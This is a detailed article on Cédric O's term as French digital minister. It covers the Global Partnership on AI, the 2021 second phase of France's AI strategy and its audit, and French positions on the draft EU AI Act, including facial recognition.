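# Cédric O as French secretary of state for digital affairs (2019–2022) and his part in AI policy

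## Cédric O's post and the launch of the Global Partnership on AI

Cédric O (born 1982) is a French entrepreneur and former politician who was secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior government post, from 31 March 2019 to 20 May 2022. During his term, France co-founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a body of governments and experts. France also began a second phase of its national AI strategy and took part in negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. In 2023 O co-founded Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models.

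O graduated from the business school HEC Paris in 2006 and worked at the aircraft engine maker Safran from 2014 to 2017. He was also treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's party during the presidential campaign of 2016–17. After Macron won, O became adviser on the digital economy to both the president and the prime minister. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), the record of a hearing in the lower house, dates that job from May 2017 to March 2019. He therefore came to office directly from the president's staff, after about two years of advising on the same subjects.

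A French secretary of state works under one or more full ministers and has only the powers that they delegate. A decree of 10 April 2019 set out O's powers, and the French government (2019) cited it in a later text on the state's computer systems. The wording of such decrees tends to leave the senior minister in control. For example, the French government (2024) gave Françoise Gatel, a minister delegate (one rank above secretary of state), the matters in her field that her senior minister chose to entrust to her. O also had no automatic right to sit in cabinet. Under the French government's *Décret du 26 juillet 2020 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2020), secretaries of state attended only for business within their remit. He could run a negotiation, answer deputies and speak for France among other digital ministers, but his superiors decided questions that divided ministries.

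O reported to two ministers, one of whom was always Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister. The other was at first the minister for public accounts, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Cédric O* (2019). After July 2020, when O became secretary of state "for the digital transition and electronic communications", it was the minister for territorial cohesion, probably because the French government (2020) had just put her in charge of rolling out digital infrastructure.

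He had many responsibilities besides AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, deputies questioned him in October 2020 about cybersecurity and 5G, the new mobile network, for which a spectrum auction had just ended. He promoted StopCovid, the government's contact-tracing app, and accused Apple of refusing to help make it work on iPhones. He and his Dutch counterpart called for an EU authority over the large platforms. He also defended France's strict security certificate for cloud services, whose requirements Germany wanted to loosen.

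Much of this work went through the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of the member governments, each amend the proposal, and it becomes law only when both adopt the same text. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months. The state in the chair, known as the presidency, drafts compromises for the other governments to discuss and later negotiates with the Parliament on behalf of them all. France held the presidency from January to June 2022.

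### From a study group to a partnership

Work on the Global Partnership began almost ten months before O took office. On 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit in Canada, Canada and France issued the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). The statement called for an "international study group" of experts from government, science, industry and civil society. The group was to work independently, with a small permanent staff, and become a point of reference for AI research results. Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, signed for France, ten weeks after Macron had presented the country's first national AI strategy. O may well have contributed to the statement as Macron's adviser, though an adviser would not have signed it.

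By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on AI. The Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau, his innovation minister Navdeep Bains and O's predecessor Mounir Mahjoubi announced its mandate together, according to *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, from the Montréal research institute Mila. The Government of Canada wrote that the panel would "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members".

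O's part began on 16 May 2019, six weeks into the job, when he and Bains published a draft declaration for the panel and an outline of its organisation after an informal meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. According to the French government's *Le Canada et la France œuvrent aux côtés de la communauté internationale* (2019), these set out ten shared values, including human rights, transparency and closing digital divides, and a structure with a steering committee, thematic working groups, a secretariat and a yearly plenary of experts. Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the EU had shown interest, but the United States had not. O also announced a conference in Paris for late October, the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, to suggest topics for the panel's first work. The panel's official launch would come in August, at the G7 summit in Biarritz.

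After the May meeting, the talks passed to the leaders' personal representatives, which the G7 ministers' summary called the "Sherpa track", so on the French side they came under the president. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders only "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, as it was by then called, "as well as other related initiatives", which was weak support for the host's own project.

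SDQuébec's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), a reposted news story, describes the Trump administration as the last holdout in the G7. The United States joined at the end of May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles as a counter to China. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank, adds that the administration disliked any echo of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, and that American membership led to the change of name. That sequence cannot be quite right, because the new name already appears in the Biarritz text, nine months before the Americans joined, though they may have objected earlier.

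The Global Partnership on AI finally launched on 15 June 2020. The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists fifteen members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Their stated aim was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects, with the Covid-19 pandemic as the first urgent subject.

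A Council and a Steering Committee of members would govern the Partnership. The secretariat went to the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, which was still settling the terms on launch day (OECD, 2020). The founders took the OECD's 2019 AI principles as their common ground. The OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI takes off* places support for the working groups on responsible AI and data governance at a centre in Montréal, and support for those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation at a centre in Paris. Inria, France's national institute for research in digital science, ran the Paris centre. On the Canadian side, Mila puts federal and Quebec funding at up to 15 million Canadian dollars over five years, and names the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as co-chair of the responsible AI group.

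Accounts differ on how much of this was O's work. A text on the website of the magazine Russian Mind gives him the most credit. It reads like the French government's own launch announcement and describes O as leading the negotiations, with the foreign ministry in support. But it also credits "two years of intensive joint work by French and Canadian digital diplomacies", and O had been in office for fourteen and a half months of those two years. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a similar account from the French chamber of commerce in Singapore (FCC Singapore), mentions the two years of diplomacy but not O. It also records that Macron himself announced the plan for two centres and an OECD secretariat at the October 2019 forum. In *Remarks by President Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2020) told Trudeau that this was an "initiative we launched together".

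The evidence of O's role is therefore fairly limited. It consists of the May 2019 publication, the announcement of the forum, a quotation at the launch, and a credit as lead negotiator in what looks like his own government's publicity. That credit is plausible, since somebody had to bring in the other countries and digital ministers were the natural people to ask. But the public record contains little about which governments he persuaded or which parts of the design he argued for.

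O gained a more visible role at the Partnership's Paris summit on 11 November 2021, when France took over the chair from Canada and he became Lead Council Chair (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit*, 2021). He left the government six months later.

### "A new IPCC"

In the week of that summit, Pierre-Alain Raphan, a deputy from O's party, asked him in the National Assembly how he meant to regulate the digital giants. O named the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, both then under negotiation, and the Global Partnership, which he called "ni plus ni moins" (neither more nor less than) a new IPCC. According to the Assembly's *Stratégie française pour l'intelligence artificielle*, he said the aim was to do for AI what had been done for the environment, and that scientists and politicians had to determine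 together what they expected of AI and what limits to set on it.

The comparison is worth taking literally because the IPCC is an unusual institution whose authority comes from its procedure. It carries out no research of its own. Every few years it publishes an assessment, written by unpaid scientists, of what existing research shows. According to Climate Access, the elected scientists who lead each working group choose the authors from lists that governments and observer organisations draw up, and from other experts known for their publications. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2018), a first draft goes to expert reviewers and a second to experts and governments.

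The governments then endorse the result, checking some documents more closely than others. According to the IPCC (2024), they approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to ensure that any change still fits the underlying report. They adopt the synthesis report section by section, and they accept the long underlying report as a whole, without debating each line. A government that has taken part in this process will find it awkward to dispute the findings afterwards.

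In 2021 the Partnership had no regular assessment of the science and no process for governments to endorse one. Its founding statement provides for neither. Its experts worked on practical projects and on reports on particular subjects, such as a draft roadmap on AI and climate change that one group presented at the COP26 climate conference. They came from industry, civil society, government and universities, and the centres in Montréal and Paris gave them staff and research support.

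O's remark about setting limits is even harder to reconcile with the Partnership's actual mandate. The IPCC itself leaves targets to governments. Brookings reports that the United States and some large European countries had insisted from the start that governments should set the rules for AI, in forums such as the OECD, and that the Partnership should supply technical tools for carrying them out. Many of the experts had joined believing they would recommend policy. If that account is right, O was promising deputies something that important members had already refused.

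The Partnership also differed from the IPCC in its membership. Nearly every state, including China, belonged to the IPCC in 2021. The Partnership admitted countries that subscribed to the OECD's principles, and the United States cited China as its reason for joining. The IPCC's main role on climate is to get rival states to agree to the same summary of the evidence, and a panel with the Partnership's membership terms could hardly do that for AI.

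In O's defence, he was speaking in question time, which leaves little room for caveats, and he presented the comparison with the IPCC partly as an aim. The panel that France and Canada had first wanted, in 2018, did resemble the IPCC, with its independent experts and its "reports and assessments", and Brookings attributes the resemblance to a deliberate Canadian choice. O was describing that panel rather than the Global Partnership on AI, which the two countries had launched about a year and a half earlier.

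### Merger into the OECD

The 2020 structure lasted four years. Brookings blames much of the trouble on the two centres. They oversaw all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control, and it is hard for a government to fund another government's research centre. Contributions were small or voluntary, staff kept leaving, and the experts produced little of use. Membership did grow, from 15 to 29. The commentary favours the OECD throughout and dates both the Canadian and the French G7 presidencies a year too early, so its verdict on the Partnership's output deserves some caution.

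The Partnership's own papers document its institutional problems. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. According to the Global Partnership's concept note (2024), members tried to negotiate a new agreement, failed, and gave themselves six more months. A working group, initially of 18 members, proposed either keeping the structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or merging with the OECD's own work on AI. The Partnership's Executive Council chose the merger in March 2024. The OECD (2024) announced the merger, with 44 countries taking part, at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July.

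The Partnership kept its name, but the centres lost control of the work. Under the concept note, the OECD secretariat drafts reports in consultation with the experts, and a Plenary of all member countries must approve them by consensus before they can carry the Partnership's name. The centres in Paris, Montréal and Tokyo sit on a steering group that prepares the Plenary's decisions, but they are only observers in the Plenary itself. They may still run their own projects under a separate label after members have had three weeks to comment, but with no money from the common budget. The annual fee fell from €54,000 to a proposed €20,000, and countries that already pay into the OECD's core budget owe nothing extra. The Partnership became slightly more like the IPCC because governments now approve its reports, although international officials draft them, whereas scientists draft the IPCC's.

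In 2026 the Partnership still operates within the OECD. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 member countries plus the EU and more than 500 experts, and ministers from the member countries met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside India's AI summit. The Paris centre still helps to test and scale up projects. AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment, the International AI Safety Report, developed outside the Partnership. It surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI (systems that can serve many different uses). Independent experts chaired by Bengio write it, and no government approves it line by line.

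## The second phase of the national AI strategy, November 2021

Macron's national AI strategy of March 2018 drew on a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani and came with about €1.5 billion of public money up to 2022. O inherited this first phase when he took office and had a larger role in the second.

### What the first phase paid for

Macron had named four aims: research and specialist training, open data, help for the industries that AI would change most, and ethics. In practice, research took nearly half of the money the state committed, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), an evaluation by the Cour des comptes, France's state auditor.

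An international jury picked four research institutes in April 2019, in Paris, Nice, Grenoble and Toulouse. These interdisciplinary institutes of AI, known as 3IA, bring university researchers together with companies. They hold 150 research chairs (funded posts for established scientists), and the state helped pay for another 43 chairs in 2020, mostly at other universities around Paris. The state also funded about 300 doctorates, and about 100 more that students did inside companies. The institutes were slow to open and started work properly only in 2021.

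The other large purchase was Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris that academic researchers can use free of charge if they publish their work openly. It opened in 2019 at 16 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), compared with 200 for the American supercomputer Summit. Extensions brought it to 37 petaflops by June 2022, but after each one researchers requested more computing time than was available.

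The rest of the first phase went less well. The state committed €114 million of the €390 million it had planned for AI in the economy, and none of the €128 million it had planned for higher education below doctoral level. About €80 million went to the Health Data Hub, a platform meant to give researchers access to French patients' data. The government put the data on an American company's cloud, which set off a long dispute over privacy and sovereignty. In late 2020 it promised to move the platform to a European host within two years, but missed that deadline.

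In all, the state committed just under €1.3 billion, a figure that had to be reconstructed because officials had kept no complete record. The Cour des comptes reports that they had great difficulty compiling one. The government also launched the second phase without evaluating the first.

### The plan of 8 November 2021

O presented the second phase with Vidal, the research minister, and they signed the foreword with Le Maire, O's superior. Most of the public money was to come from two national investment programmes: the fourth Programme d'investissements d'avenir (PIA4) and France 2030, a €54 billion plan that Macron had announced a month earlier. A national coordinator, Renaud Vedel, ran the strategy from the economy ministry. A secretariat under the prime minister managed the investment funds, so O did not control the plan's budget.

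The Ministère de l'Économie's *Nouvelle phase de la stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (2021), the press release of that day, contains the following budget, in millions of euros:

| Purpose | Public | Private | European | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 134 | – | – | 134 |
| Decentralised and embedded AI | 265 | 310 | 60 | 635 |
| Trustworthy AI | 111 | 105 | 10 | 226 |
| Diffusion of AI in the economy | 259 | 86 | 16 | 361 |
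| Skills and talent | 776 | 5 | – | 781 |
| Total | 1,545 | 506 | 86 | 2,137 |

Just over half of the public money, €776 million of €1,545 million, goes to skills. The release also announces €1.22 billion for new kinds of AI. That figure is the sum of the three middle rows, so more than a third of it is private money. It already includes the smaller amounts listed after it, such as €25 million to help small firms, so adding them would count them twice.

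Some of the figures contradict each other. The release gives PIA4's contribution as €557 million, but its amounts by period (€228 million for 2021–22 and €420 million for 2023–25) add up to €648 million. The longer press kit, the Ministère de l'Économie's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), lists €329 million for the later years, which brings the total to €557 million, although €648 million also appears elsewhere in it. The lower figure is probably right, because adding €700 million from France 2030 and €288 million from other sources gives exactly €1,545 million. The press kit also gives an overall total of €2.22 billion, which is what one gets by counting the European €86 million twice.

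About €500 million of the skills money was for a few teaching centres that could compete with the best in the world. The other €276 million was for a broader programme, with a target of at least 2,000 undergraduates, 1,500 master's students and 200 extra doctoral students a year.

The biggest industrial bet was on embedded AI, which runs inside a car, a train or a factory robot rather than in a data centre, as most AI services do. The ministers expected the market for embedded AI chips to triple by 2025, to more than $50 billion, and thought the American technology giants had not yet captured it. France's carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and defence companies were also obvious customers. The target was 10 to 15% of the world market by 2025, which was very ambitious for a programme with €265 million of public money. A related aim was "frugal" AI, which needs less energy, data and computing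 power. The plan set aside €120 million, two-thirds of it public, to try out frugal systems with local authorities in buildings, transport and farming.

The main project for trustworthy AI was Confiance.ai, which had begun in the first phase. Companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales worked with public laboratories on software for testing and certifying AI in critical systems, where an error can kill people. The ministers expected the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed that April, to increase demand for these tools. According to the release, investment in trustworthy AI would rise from €45 million to €271 million, but the larger figure includes the original €45 million, so the new funding was €226 million.

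The money for diffusion covered several smaller measures:

- €32 million of public money for software platforms, in particular scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning tools that began at Inria and that millions of data scientists use
- €25 million to help 500 small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, with an audit, a choice of projects and support for the first steps (the press kit's list of targets has 400 firms)
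- €40 million for incubators, in order to triple the number of AI start-ups that come out of basic research

O said the strategy had to "transformer l'essai" of the first phase, a rugby phrase meaning to convert the try, and produce "les futurs champions de l'IA". He meant that French laboratories were strong and companies now had to come out of them. He said that start-ups and established firms badly lacked people with the right skills, which explains why training took half of the public money in a plan about business. In the foreword he signed, he also argued that France had to be good at AI to keep control of its technological future.

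### Large language models before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT almost thirteen months later, on 30 November 2022. The 2021 press kit does mention large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, but as an example of what researchers were doing with the Jean Zay supercomputer. An international consortium led by Hugging Face, a Franco-American start-up, was running the largest project on it, which aimed to build an open, multilingual model that could compete with the best existing ones. LightOn, a French start-up, was developing models for individual European languages. None of the plan's budgeted measures was specifically for language models.

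The consortium finished its model, BLOOM, in July 2022, two months after O left office. The Cour des comptes considers it a scientific success, about as good as OpenAI's GPT-3, but regrets that nobody turned it into a product comparable to ChatGPT. It believes the project lacked strong management that could have brought in companies and enough money. The finding is awkward for a strategy whose stated aim was to turn research into business. The government knew about the research, which was already running on a public computer.

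Scientists had not foreseen the change either. The Cour notes that the plan's research programme, which the state designed from late 2021 after consulting researchers widely, did not treat generative AI as a priority. The ministers' choice of embedded and trustworthy AI was reasonable given the strengths of French industry, but they were wrong to leave so little room for a technology that their own press kit described as a world-class project.

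The government corrected this in 2023, after O's departure, by making generative AI a fourth priority and giving it €136 million. Of this, €58 million was for open models and data, and €40 million was for expanding Jean Zay, whose power more than tripled to 126 petaflops. At the start of that year, France had one company working on generative AI models. Within months it had about ten, including Mistral AI, which O co-founded. The Cour credits the state with helping to start this growth, and cites several rankings that put France first in Europe for generative AI. State money can explain only part of the growth, because the €58 million programme had paid out only €9 million by June 2025, while French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024.

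### The auditor's evaluation

The Cour des comptes published its evaluation in November 2025. It found that the government had carried out most of the second phase only from 2023, and with less money than planned. The table below gives the amounts in millions of euros as of 30 June 2025. "Committed" means the state had formally promised the money to a project.

| Priority | Budget | Committed | Paid |
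|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 525 | 136 |
| Generative AI and computing | 136 | 109 | 50 |
| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | 221 | 185 | 95 |
| Adoption by companies | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

The state had paid 35% of what it had committed, or 27% of the budget. The Cour also calculates that the budget was a third lower than the one announced in 2021. That probably exaggerates the cut, because the €1,055 million is France 2030 money, which by then included PIA4, whereas the original €1,545 million also counted €288 million from ministries, local authorities and other sources. Without that €288 million, the budget fell from €1,257 million to €1,055 million, or about 16%.

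The delays are harder to excuse. Most programmes committed their first money one to three years after the government announced them. The largest programme, the "IA Clusters", was also the slowest. These nine university centres took over from the 3IA institutes and were the main result of the promise of world-class teaching. The government announced them in November 2021 and committed the first money in November 2024, two and a half years after O had left. In the meantime it cut their budget from €450 million to €360 million and their contracts from seven years to five. Even the call for embedded AI projects, which opened on the day of the announcement, led to no commitments until May 2023 (the Cour's table has 2003, which must be an error).

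The Cour blames the delay on the complicated procedures of France 2030, under which the prime minister must approve any investment above €15 million, which takes months. Officials also waited for political confirmation at yearly events such as VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Part of the delay was more justified, because the state sent project proposals back several times to improve them. O was in charge for only the first six months of this period, so he bears little responsibility for how slowly the money moved. The choice of priorities and the decision to start without an evaluation date from his time in office.

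Results are difficult to compare with the 2021 targets, except for some measures, because the government replaced the targets in 2024 with four general indicators, such as the number of people trained. One measure that can still be compared is IA Booster, a scheme for small firms run by the public investment bank, Bpifrance. The scheme lost €15 million of its €25 million budget in 2023, but about 700 firms still paid for a first diagnosis, well above the target. Only about 120 went on to choose a solution and plan its introduction, and no money was left to help them test one. The national coordinator's office itself judged the scheme's impact limited.

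The Cour calls France's position in embedded AI fragile. Large companies are adopting the technology quickly, but French hardware makers struggle to stand out from foreign competitors and to raise money. The trials of frugal AI with local authorities had €19 million, compared with the €80 million of public money planned in 2021, and about a dozen authorities took part. Trustworthy AI did better. Confiance.ai has put more than a hundred software components online, and France won a place in all five of the EU's calls for AI testing facilities. Scikit-learn and related libraries received €8 million, and the start-up Probabl now develops them commercially.

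The number of French AI start-ups has doubled since 2021, to more than 1,000, but this total doesn't show whether the strategy met its target of tripling the number that come from basic research. France also rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index, an international ranking, between September 2024 and September 2025. The Cour presents this as an early sign of progress, but the clusters had only just begun to receive money, so the second phase can hardly explain much of such a sudden rise. Better evidence for the clusters is that, in most of them, companies agreed to contribute far more than the required 20%.

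The Cour's main criticism is that the second phase did little for people outside the AI sector, although its declared purpose was to spread AI through the economy. Support for companies adopting AI received 1% of the budget. The state spent none of the strategy's money on AI in public administration after 2023, and it did not adapt schools or general university courses. The clusters mostly pay for temporary jobs, which are a poor basis for permanent degree courses. To improve coordination, the Cour wants a secretary-general for AI who reports to the prime minister and controls the whole budget.

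Ministries and agencies could answer the provisional findings in writing, and the Cour held hearings in September 2025 before finishing the report. The report includes some of the government's reasoning. Officials cut IA Booster because they thought investing in promising French start-ups would spread AI faster than advising one firm at a time. They preferred to consult experts because they expected fixed indicators to go out of date quickly. The strategy was also only part of the state's effort. Officials estimated that France 2030 as a whole had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024, which helps to answer the complaint about money, but not the one about schools and public services. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI, the deputy Valentin has since contrasted the Cour's findings with the government's description of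 France as a leading AI power.

The government announced a third phase in February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. The prime minister argued in *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) that the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had reopened the race. The new phase covers computing power, talent, wider use of AI and trustworthy AI, but the Cour des comptes found that the money announced for it was far less than for the first two.

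## The Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 and the French response

When O and his colleagues presented the second phase in November 2021, the AI Act was still a draft. The European Commission had proposed it on 21 April, after publishing a white paper in February 2020 and consulting about 1,200 companies, governments, citizens and others. The law would apply to anyone who sold AI systems in the EU, including foreign companies, and to anyone who used them there, except for private purposes. It would exempt purely military systems.

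The draft's definition of AI covered statistical and rule-based software as well as machine learning, which critics thought far too broad. Gaumond (2021) replied in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that meeting the definition did not in itself impose any duties. A spam filter built on Bayesian statistics would face no new rules, while a system that used the same mathematics to decide which emergency patients to treat first probably would.

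### What the proposal banned and what it allowed

The Commission's wording appears in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working table in which governments entered comments beside each article. Article 5 banned four practices:

- subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in a way likely to harm them
- exploiting the weaknesses of a group, due to age or disability, with the same result
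- "social scoring" by public authorities, where a poor score leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties
- police use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database.

Companies could sell high-risk systems only under strict conditions. Some of these systems were safety components of products that already needed outside inspection, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The others were for use in eight listed areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and democratic processes.

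Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to reduce its risks, use good and representative data, document how it worked and make it log its operation automatically. The provider also had to explain the system's limits to users and make sure a person could override or stop it. Most providers of stand-alone systems could check their own compliance and attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European rules. Remote biometric identification needed an outside assessment unless the provider followed common European standards. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the bans or the data rules.

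The draft set lighter duties for chatbots, deepfakes and systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric features. It gave people a right to know when they were dealing with one, with some exemptions for crime detection. It imposed no new duties on everything else, which the Commission believed to be the vast majority of AI in use, but encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. Article 53 provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies could develop and test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

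### One facial recognition system, from phone to station

Because the proposal's rules depended on the use, the same software could fall under several of them. The proposal added no duties for facial recognition used to unlock a phone, for example, because the phone only compares a face deliberately held up to it with the stored face of its owner. It does not identify people at a distance or search a database for a stranger. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applied.

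The company then adapts its software for use in a railway station, which counts as publicly accessible:

| Use | Level | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking the owner's phone | Minimal risk | No new duties |
| A shop in the station watches for known thieves | High risk | Assessment before use, logs, human oversight |
| Police search yesterday's recordings for a suspect | High risk | The same |
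| Police scan the crowd live | Banned, with exceptions | Only for listed purposes, with authorisation, plus the high-risk duties |

In both high-risk cases, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The shop would also need a legal basis under the GDPR, which generally forbids companies from identifying people by their biometric data.

The police could scan crowds live for three purposes: to find particular victims, such as a missing child; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; or to find suspects in serious crimes. France would first have to pass a law allowing it. A judge or an independent authority would also have to approve each use, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, the police could start scanning and seek approval afterwards. Gaumond considered the exceptions rather broad because the third covered 32 kinds of offence,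 including computer-related and environmental crime.

The police could not avoid the ban by delaying a search for a few minutes, because "real-time" included short delays. But they could search the recordings the next day without meeting any of the three conditions. This distinction became one of the main disputes in France.

### O's case for trials

In an interview with Le Monde in October 2019, eighteen months before the proposal, O argued for trials of facial recognition. He said that good rules needed evidence from practice and that European companies needed room to develop their products. In March 2020, Edition Multimédi@ (2020), a trade journal, reported that he wanted to launch such trials. By then, the Commission had considered a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public places while drafting its white paper, but had decided to call for a European debate instead.

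Others made the same argument. In September 2019, a research note from the Gendarmerie nationale, one of France's two national police forces, had called for a legal framework that allowed scientific experiments. It acknowledged that the Vichy regime's identity registers had left the French with a lasting distrust of state files, but argued that the country should get past "purely ideological" positions. A bill in the Assemblée nationale later made a similar case for trials, which were meant to show both whether the law needed to change and where to draw red lines.

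The industrial argument also had some substance. According to an article from IHEMI (2019), the interior ministry's institute for advanced studies, the accuracy of facial recognition depended on the algorithms and the quality of the data, and laboratories needed large collections of faces to improve their systems. European law restricted the use of such data. According to the same article, the technology was still so imperfect that a person had to confirm its results, which is a reason both to test it and to keep it out of real decisions.

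O's view of the AI Act proposal itself is harder to establish, because no statement by him about it from April to December 2021 has come to light. He did not include it among the EU laws he named in the National Assembly that November, and the second phase of the AI strategy treated it mainly as a source of demand for French testing tools. Neither this evidence nor his support for trials in 2019 shows whether he thought the exceptions for the police were too wide or too narrow.

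### What the French government asked for

On France's behalf, O signed one document on the future law, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, an October 2020 position paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states. *Politico* reported that Denmark had initiated the paper, so the wording may not be his, but he endorsed it as the responsible minister.

The fourteen governments accepted that AI needed a common European framework and wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They thought the Commission should judge risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, not only by the sector using AI. For most purposes they preferred soft law, meaning voluntary measures such as self-regulation and a European label for trustworthy systems. New legislation would fill gaps in existing law, and "research, experiments and pilot projects" could help find them.

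This is close to O's 2019 argument, except that in the paper European companies gain a "first-mover advantage" by being more trustworthy than their competitors, whereas in the interview they needed freedom to test. The paper doesn't mention facial recognition. Germany, which held the presidency at the time, did not sign, and Justicia's *EU nations call for ‘soft law solutions’ in future Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2020) noted that the softer approach could conflict with the German position.

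The proposal of April 2021 went about halfway towards what the fourteen governments wanted. It left most AI to voluntary codes, and it required the Commission to weigh the probability and severity of harm before adding anything to the high-risk list. But it still organised the list by area of use, and the duties for systems on it were binding.

France was more explicit about facial recognition in the consultation on the white paper. According to Gaumond, France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark argued that identifying people in public spaces might be justified for important reasons of public security, and that the law should allow it under strict conditions. Most members of the public who answered the online survey wanted a ban. The Commission's ban with exceptions was a compromise between these positions, although in practice it gave the four governments much of what they had asked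 for.

The member governments then examined the draft in a working party on telecommunications. Their digital ministers discussed it at an informal remote meeting on 14 October 2021, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States start discussions on artificial intelligence*. The Council of the European Union recorded afterwards that the ministers supported a single set of rules for all sectors, but this was a collective position and does not show what O contributed.

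The French government's written comments appear in a second working table, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), dated 18 November, ten days after the launch of the second phase. France proposed adding that AI had important uses in protecting the public and that "the use of AI for such objectives should be allowed". Other additions would have kept sensitive information secret and made clear that the Act did not stop security forces from adapting their tools when criminals adopted AI. France also wanted the text to specify that prisons were not publicly accessible spaces, which would put them outside the ban on live identification. The Commission had already agreed with this interpretation.

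France had a similar worry about national security. The Commission believed that the Act did not cover national security, because the EU treaties leave it to member states. France replied that the EU's Court of Justice might disagree unless the text expressly excluded it. At least eight other governments, including Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, also asked for an exclusion. Sweden cited recent judgments in which the court had not accepted the treaty article as sufficient.

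France also wanted developers to be able to keep part of their training and test data for as long as a system was in use, despite the GDPR's principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. It sought an exception to the rule that every high-risk system must pass an assessment before use. The Council of the European Union blacked out the terms of that exception when it released the document, so its purpose is unclear.

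These comments came from the French government as a whole, and O's name is not on them. The passages on prisons and criminal groups look more like the interior ministry's concerns than a digital minister's, though the table does not identify who drafted them.

### Stricter views from French public bodies

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, took nearly the opposite view in a joint opinion adopted with its European counterparts on 18 June 2021. According to CNIL's *Artificial intelligence*, the authorities considered remote biometric identification in public spaces so dangerous that they wanted the ban to have no exceptions. They also wanted to ban systems that sort people by supposed ethnicity, gender or political or sexual orientation, and most systems that infer emotions. In their view, a "high-risk" label and a CE mark should never be taken as permission to use a system that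 broke data protection law.

The opinion was only advisory, and the CNIL had an institutional interest in the outcome because it wanted data protection authorities to become the national supervisors for AI. But its position on facial recognition in public spaces was consistent with its earlier calls for a democratic debate, and it did not oppose innovation in general. It welcomed regulatory sandboxes and had opened its own at the start of 2021.

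The CNCDH, the independent national commission on human rights, adopted its opinion unanimously on 7 April 2022, while O was still in office. According to ActuIA, a French news site on AI, it recommended banning remote biometric identification in public except in cases of serious and imminent threats to people or vital installations. That would have ended live searches for suspects in past crimes. Its position was therefore stricter than the European Commission's but more lenient than the CNIL's. The CNCDH also recommended giving people the right to a human review of important decisions based on algorithms, and extending the ban on social scoring to private companies.

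### The dispute over experimentation

*AI Regulation*, by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, went further than either public body. The group said the proposal repeated the French government's rhetoric about needing more experimentation. It saw trials as a way to normalise surveillance, and argued that the exceptions turned the ban on facial recognition into an authorisation. It also saw no real difference between scanning a crowd live and running the same search a few hours later.

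The group's best evidence came from French practice. The mayor's office in Nice had sent the CNIL its impact assessment for a facial recognition trial only a few days before the trial began, which left little time for scrutiny. Cities had told the CNIL about many other trials, but the public could not see the files. French police were already using facial recognition on a large scale. A later report by the Assemblée nationale supports the point about the police. It describes a police file, in use since 2012, that includes facial recognition software, and warns that heavy use of the file has weakened its legal safeguards.

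La Quadrature's claim about French influence is less certain. Similar language doesn't prove that the Commission was following the French government. The French submission to the consultation is better evidence, because it asked for much the same outcome. The group also feared that sandboxes would free companies from the law while they experimented. The CNIL's own sandbox instead gave selected projects extra help to comply with existing rules.

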